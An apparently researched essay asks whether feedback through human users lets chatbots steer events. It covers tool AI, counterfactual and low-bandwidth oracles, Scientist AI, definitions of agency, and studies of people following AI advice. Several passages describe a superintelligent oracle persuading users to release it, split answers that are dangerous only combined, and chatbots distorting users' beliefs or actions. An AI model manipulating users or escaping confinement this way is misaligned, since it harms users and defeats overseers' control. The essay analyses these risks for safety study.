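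The number of rounds doesn't show which posts were better, either. Thirteen rounds may mean that Claude kept missing the point, or that the writer cared about the result and kept improving it. To isolate the product's effect, Anthropic would have to give the same writers the same model and source material, randomly assign each writer to the chat or Claude Code, and have readers rate the finished posts without knowing which product was used.

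## Does a slow, human-read channel keep an AI system from steering events?

Whether a chatbot gets too little feedback to steer events depends partly on which kind of feedback matters. The best-known proposals for safe question-answering AI differ on this.

### What tools, oracles and the Scientist AI must not learn

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organization that worked on AI risk. In his description, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route that the driver can follow or ignore.

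Karnofsky's tool treats its data as fixed. It can recommend that people collect more, or take a few simple actions that its programmers have approved in advance, such as calling a search service. These rules allow a user to paste in an error, and arguably allow an ordinary web search. A scheduled task that reads someone's email and decides what to look up next comes closer to breaking them. Karnofsky thought a tool would be safe mainly because it has no overall goal, and so no reason to trick anyone, rather than because it lacks feedback. When he discussed feedback, he meant the kind that people need. He argued that complex plans usually fail without it, so nobody should switch on an all-powerful agent based on an untested theory.

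Armstrong and O'Rorke made a much darker assumption. Their oracle, a system that only answers questions, is superintelligent, maximizes its reward, and can write at least one answer that would get its users to release it. Confinement alone doesn't help against such a system, a warning that *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats. Armstrong and O'Rorke instead tried to leave the oracle with nothing to gain from manipulation. Their "counterfactual oracle" gets

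reward = *I*<sub>*E*</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is its answer, *F* is the quantity it has to predict, and *S* is a score for accuracy. *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 1 in a rare "erasure", when nobody reads the answer and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. Otherwise *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 0, and the oracle shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. With a suitable score, such as −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, its best answer is the value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the answer. Influencing readers can't raise its reward, because it earns a reward only when it has no readers.

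An oracle made safe in this way can be wrong when people read its predictions, as Armstrong and O'Rorke showed by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company on course to make 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them. People sometimes want that kind of prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where a warning is useful if it leads people to prevent what it predicts.

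The counterfactual oracle learns from the world, but never from what its readers did. Training a chatbot on users' ratings or follow-up messages restores that feedback, since both come from people who read the answers. An error message that a user pastes into the chat also restores it if training rewards the model for how the whole conversation turned out.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also designed a "low-bandwidth oracle", which picks each answer from a list that its operators consider safe. People do read these answers, and the oracle's reward can depend on what happens next, but only for one question at a time. If rewards built up over many questions, the oracle could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. Even if every 5-bit message is safe, two of them make a 10-bit message that may not be. An ordinary chatbot has no such list, and long conversations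 and memory connect one answer to the next.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate how likely an answer is to be true. In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and a goal. The Scientist AI would have no goal and almost no freedom of action. It would learn from a fixed set of data, without a feedback loop through the outside world, and keep no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could turn it into an agent by feeding its own answers and new observations into the next question. Chat software does this every time it resends a conversation with a new message at the end, so a user who pastes in a single error message would break the proposal's conditions. Memory, web retrieval and connected accounts would break them too.

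Bengio and colleagues' own plan for scientific research still includes a feedback loop in which the system suggests experiments, people run them, and the results become part of its data for the next round. They expect this to be safe because the system would favor experiments that best distinguish between competing theories and would screen out dangerous ones. They accept slow feedback about what is true but try to exclude feedback about whether an answer achieved something.

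### Why developers add feedback anyway

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to Karnofsky that developers and users will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. One advantage is speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach each decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed unless developers also remove the person.

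By the same rule, removing the person sometimes saves little time. A sore heel takes weeks to heal whoever manages the treatment, so an agent would hardly speed up the healing.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to observe. A medical trial that checks its results along the way can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An agent can also always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should perform at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But a system that performs better on average can still do more harm when it fails, so people may accept a slower one.

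An advice-only chatbot can also recommend replacing it with an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a capable AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the AI itself is one of the resources they can use. For example, a chatbot asked how to keep a website running overnight might sensibly suggest giving an agent access to the server. It could suggest this without wanting power, by correctly estimating what would work.

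### Experiments through the user

A chatbot can already choose what to observe if the user cooperates. Suppose a kitchen circuit breaker keeps tripping, and one of eight appliances is at fault. The chatbot writes, "Unplug everything, reset the breaker, plug in these four and tell me what happens." If the breaker trips, one of those four is at fault. Otherwise, it is one of the other four. Halving the group twice more identifies the appliance in three rounds, while testing one at a time could take seven.

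In this example the chatbot designs an experiment, the user carries it out, and the result determines the next one. Each reply contains only one bit of information, but three bits are enough because the tests are well chosen. The slow channel therefore limits the chatbot less than the number of messages suggests. But the data-rate theorem implies that even with good questions, a chatbot can't control something whose errors double every second through a user who replies every few minutes.

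Karnofsky would presumably still call this chatbot a tool, since he allowed a tool to request data and explain why. The user can see the request and decline it, but how much protection that gives depends on whether the user understands the test. Most people can judge whether it is safe to plug in a kettle, but far fewer can judge a request to change a medicine's dose for a week and report how they feel.

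### Whether a chatbot counts as an agent

Running experiments looks like something an agent does, but whether it is depends on the definition of "agent." *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on an icy floor with cheese to its right 90% of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse has had enough trials to learn this, it switches to going left, because going right would succeed only 30% of the time. That switch makes the mouse an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't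 an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Thermostats are a harder case. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room got cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that when a system is trained by trial and error and its policy is then frozen, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally isn't.

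To apply the test to a chatbot, suppose a plumber has connected someone's hot and cold pipes the wrong way round. The chatbot tells the person to turn the lever left for hot water, and the water runs cold.

Within one conversation, the user reports this and the chatbot says to turn the lever right. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. If it means the model's weights, nothing has changed and the chatbot is like the frozen policy. If it means the advice this user gets about this tap, the policy has adapted. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post about *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey raised the general difficulty that someone has to decide what counts as a physical system's policy before applying the definition to it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the similar criticism that two descriptions of essentially the same system can get different verdicts.

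Whether a chatbot can steer events across one user's conversations depends on memory. Without it, the chatbot starts each new chat with the same wrong advice. If memory has stored "hot and cold are reversed", the chatbot gives the right advice from the first message, much as the mouse uses what it learned in earlier trials. It is therefore more reasonable to call the model and its memory together an agent than the model alone, at least when the memory system saves the result and retrieves it later.

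One household's memory doesn't help other users. But if plumbers everywhere began to swap the pipes, and users' reports of the change entered the training data, a later model could give everyone different advice. By this definition, the company's whole process of collecting chats and training on them can be an agent, although it adapts slowly and includes many people.

That process can also adapt to people. Kenton and colleagues examined a plan to reward recommender systems for predicted clicks instead of real ones, to stop them from manipulating people. If the predictions come from past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore what the system recommends. So the system could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though its reward doesn't include live clicks.

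A chatbot trained on user ratings has the same structure, and its ratings may also reward the wrong things. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on such ratings without correcting for this would tend to get more such conversations.

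### Whose goal the feedback serves

A system can use feedback well without having a goal of its own. The chatbot in the kitchen example adapts its tests to find the faulty appliance because the user asked it to, and it would apply the same skill to another goal if someone gave it one. To steer events against people's wishes, a system would need both feedback and a goal that conflicts with theirs.

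Researchers have some evidence that language models can pursue goals, but much less about where those goals come from. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B on navigating a grid toward a goal the researchers had set. The model's performance depended on the task's difficulty and held up against changes that didn't matter to the goal, as one would expect of a goal-directed system. But simple changes to the internal states that seemed to represent the task didn't reliably change what the model did.

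*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that no existing experiment on deceptive behavior shows that the objective behind it is the model's own. When researchers put an objective in the prompt, that objective already explains the behavior. Whether models have objectives of their own remains an open question, and good use of feedback, in a chat or anywhere else, can't settle it.

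Feedback can also mislead when nobody has a bad goal, as it did in the college essay experiment.

### Many slow conversations at once

A person may take a day to report a result, but a popular chatbot has many users. If a million of them each reported one result a day, about 12 reports would arrive every second. This is probably the strongest objection to calling a human-read channel slow.

More users allow more experiments at the same time, but they don't make any one experiment faster. A runner who tries a new exercise every two weeks gets through 26 in a year. A thousand runners could test a thousand exercises in the first two weeks, if someone gathered and compared the results. But a treatment that needs ten adjustments, each based on the result of the one before, would still take 20 weeks. The robotic laboratory likewise ran far more reactions per round but hardly more rounds. A plan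 that needs many corrections gains little from extra users unless many of its steps can run at the same time.

The chatbot also can't use results from one conversation in another unless memory, the web or training connects them. Otherwise, the 12 reports a second stay in thousands of separate conversations.

A different product design could pool results much faster than training does. Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool, estimates traffic partly from its users' phones, so drivers who follow its routes supply data for the next driver's route within minutes. They can ignore the advice, and none of them has to type a report. Branwen notes that drivers who follow such apps can change the traffic and sometimes make it worse, because the best route for each driver may not be best for all of them. A feedback loop that runs through people can therefore be fast, large and hard for any one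 of them to notice.

Scale also matters without any pooling, because all copies of a model share the same weights and give similar advice. A small bias toward one medicine or political argument would push in the same direction in every conversation. The total effect would be large, but because the loop is open, the model couldn't correct it or aim it more precisely.

Identical copies also cause problems for restricted oracles. Armstrong and O'Rorke warned that after an oracle's answer is erased, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because people would then read the prediction that the erasure was meant to hide. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the same forecast constantly breaks this rule, and erasing one copy's answer changes almost nothing because the other users still read the same forecast.

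### Whether people refuse

However many conversations an AI system has, a person in each one decides whether to act on its advice. That person can refuse, wait or notice that something is wrong, but this is a safeguard only if people actually do these things.

Many people do what chatbots suggest. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, and that the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation. These results are self-reported, and following sensible advice isn't a failure of judgment. Refusal is also common,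 since between a quarter and two fifths of people didn't follow the advice, but the figures don't show whether the advice they refused was bad.

Advice changed people's decisions less when money was involved. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it with GPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but average donations were £26, £28 and £30, with no significant differences. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment with 400 participants, how far people ended up from the AI's recommendation depended mainly on how far from it they started.

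The donation result is weak evidence that people would resist pressure, because the AI applied hardly any. It affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of chats and never openly challenged it. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average.

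Other experiments did use advisers that pushed people toward wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct, they came to rely on the good assistant 67% of the time and on the bad one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the bad assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the good one did no better, at 38%.

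Participants knew little that would help them check the advice. The questions were so hard that students who tried them in advance got 47% right, compared with 50% for guessing. People know more about their own jobs and families, but Jones and colleagues also found that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when participants were already very confident. Participants who were less sure got little protection from reading the argument carefully.

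Jones and colleagues found that reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Branwen expected people to check a tool less as they came to trust it. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot and found that they took its advice slightly more often over time. Advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happened even when the AI was wrong and people earned money for accuracy, although the study's questions were designed to make the AI fail.

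People therefore need feedback too, to learn when to refuse a chatbot's advice. A programmer who runs bad code finds out within seconds and trusts the next answer less. Someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not find out for twenty years. The same delay keeps the result from both the user and the chatbot, so people are least able to learn when to refuse in the areas where the chatbot's feedback is slowest.

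Some users also remove the delay. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges in which people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its messages word for word, and came straight back for the next one. Claude also told them when to send the messages, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". These users acted for the chatbot and returned with the results, with little sign that they weighed its advice first.

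The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would still mean 100,000 affected conversations a day. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and wrote that "it wasn't me", but they noticed the harm only after someone else had read the message.
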